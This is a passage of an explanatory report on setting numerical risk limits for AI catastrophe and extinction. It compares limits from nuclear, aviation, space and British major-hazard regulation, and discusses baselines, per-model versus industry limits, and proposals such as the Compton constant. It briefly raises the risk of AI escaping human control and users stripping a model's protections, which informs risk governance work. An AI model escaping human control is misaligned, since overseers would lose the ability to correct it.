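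Russell also told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". He was comparing his limit with estimates from the heads of AI companies, which Whitworth gives as 10% for Google's Sundar Pichai and 25% for Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports similar estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. These are not yearly probabilities, and not all of them refer to extinction. A 10% chance spread over a century is about 0.1% a year, which gives the factors Russell stated. Spread over a decade, it is about 1% a year, and the factors are about ten times as large.

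Max Tegmark of MIT and three of his students want companies to calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, but their proposal, as reported, sets no limit on that probability. They call it the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Compton recalled approving the first nuclear test after he put the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million. That is about the total risk that Russell's looser limit would allow over 33 years.

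### Why no test could verify these limits

The zero-failure formula requires 300 million years without human extinction to show with 95% confidence that its yearly probability is below 1 in 100 million. Showing that the probability is below the limit set by the British line of slope −1 would require 2.4 trillion years. Survival is also weak evidence, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

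American aviation has a similar-looking limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. But airlines can accumulate a billion hours over the years by flying thousands of aircraft at once, and investigators can learn from each crash.

A developer might instead calculate a small probability from larger ones that it can test. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times would all fail together once in a billion times. But if there is a one-in-a-million chance that a hidden flaw disables all three, the true probability is about a thousand times higher. The safety argument may also contain a serious mistake. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, and the yearly risk would then be 1 in 10,000, the overall yearly risk is at least 1 in 10 million, however low the argument's own estimate is. That is ten times Russell's looser limit.

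It takes much less evidence to conclude that a system exceeds such a limit. Anyone who puts the yearly risk of extinction from AI at one in a million or more must conclude that it exceeds all four limits in the table, so the choice of limit makes no practical difference to them. The burden of proof matters far more. The limit would hardly ever stop a release if regulators had to demonstrate a breach, but if developers had to demonstrate compliance, they could not release any model that might conceivably cause extinction.

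### Site, model, developer or industry

The British limit applies to one site at a time. If each of the country's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites were exactly at the limit, an accident with 50 or more deaths would happen somewhere in Britain every three or four years on average. An AI model can operate in every country at once, so it is unclear whether to compare it with one site or with many.

The limit depends heavily on what an AI model is compared with. Under the line of slope −1, a model compared with a single site would be allowed a yearly extinction probability of 1.3 in a trillion. Compared with all British sites together, it would be allowed 1 in 570 million. If the whole world had as many sites per person as Britain, it would have about 165,000, and a model compared with all of them would be allowed 1 in 5 million. The single-site comparison doesn't account for how many people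 use the model and benefit from it, while the worldwide comparison allows one developer as much risk as an entire global industry.

Regulators could scale the limit to the benefits instead. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators adopted aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, measuring benefits by company revenue. Revenue is a poor measure for AI because it misses much of the value of scientific advances. A limit based on revenue would also let a developer cause three times as much expected harm if its sales tripled.

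A developer can get around a limit on each model by releasing several models, or several versions of one. Twenty models that each carry a 1-in-100-million risk of extinction together carry a risk of about 1 in 5 million. A limit on each developer prevents this, but the total can still rise whenever a new company enters the market. For extinction, the total risk is what matters, because the harm is the same whichever company's model causes it, and only a limit on the whole industry controls that total.

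Nobody has proposed a convincing way to divide an industry-wide limit among companies. Equal shares would shrink with each new competitor, while shares based on past use would favour the largest companies. On a smaller scale, *CENTRY* proposes a "risk budget" that limits the risk contributed by each component of an AI system. Because the budget is measured in expected harm, the components' limits can be added up to a total, unlike limits based on a criterion line.

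Similar problems arise when a regulator sets separate limits for different dangers. American space regulators used to allow a rocket launch to pose a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the previous total of 90. AI companies mostly judge cyber, biological and other risks one at a time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies rarely explain in their frameworks whether several risks that are acceptable separately are acceptable together.

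### Total risk or added risk

For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit only the increase in risk from AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this approach to models that anyone can download. A model that only offers abilities that are already cheap and available elsewhere adds very little risk. But according to the framework, a comparison on the day of release does not show how much harm could follow, because users can later modify the model and weaken its protections.

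The result depends on the baseline. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and attackers need only one of them to cause an extra $10 billion of expected harm a year. Compared with a world that already has the other model, each adds no expected harm, although together they add $10 billion. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework already allows the company to justify a deployment by how much risk it adds relative to competitors' models.

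A company that compares each model with its own previous one has a similar problem. If every release adds $0.5 billion of expected harm, each stays under a limit of $1 billion, but ten releases add a total of $5 billion.

A fixed baseline avoids both problems. OpenAI's biology threshold, for example, compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. But every year it becomes harder to estimate what the world would be like without modern AI, because criminals and defenders both change their methods. Loss of control over an AI system needs no baseline. Murray and colleagues note that this danger has no equivalent without AI, so the added risk is the total risk.

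### Should AI limits come from older industries?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI used in weapons, defence and critical infrastructure should meet the risk limits that already apply in those fields. They accuse AI developers of using an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify looser standards. They take as their model Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure risks and let society's institutions decide which to accept.

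Russell is much more worried about extinction than Khlaaf and West are, but he agrees with them about who should set risk limits. NDTV reports that he urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

The case for existing limits is strongest when AI replaces part of a system that already has one. If a language model helps to run a reactor, the operator must still show that the reactor meets its existing limit. A general-purpose model has no single use, and engineers cannot list its possible accidents as they can for a reactor. Khlaaf and West would probably answer that a developer who cannot specify the use has no basis for calling the model safe. That is a good reason to keep the model out of a reactor, but it does not help set a numerical risk limit for a chatbot.

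In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call for governments and companies to adopt "good, not perfect" thresholds now, with a safety margin for uncertainty. They acknowledge that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. The margin would have to be at least as wide as that range. If an estimate could be a thousand times too low, a tenfold margin would offer little protection, but a thousandfold margin might rule out nearly everything.

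Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule, so they would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. Exceeding a threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to carry out more tests. The Dutch use their criterion line in much the same way. But if a developer underestimates a risk and its estimate falls below the threshold, no review is triggered.
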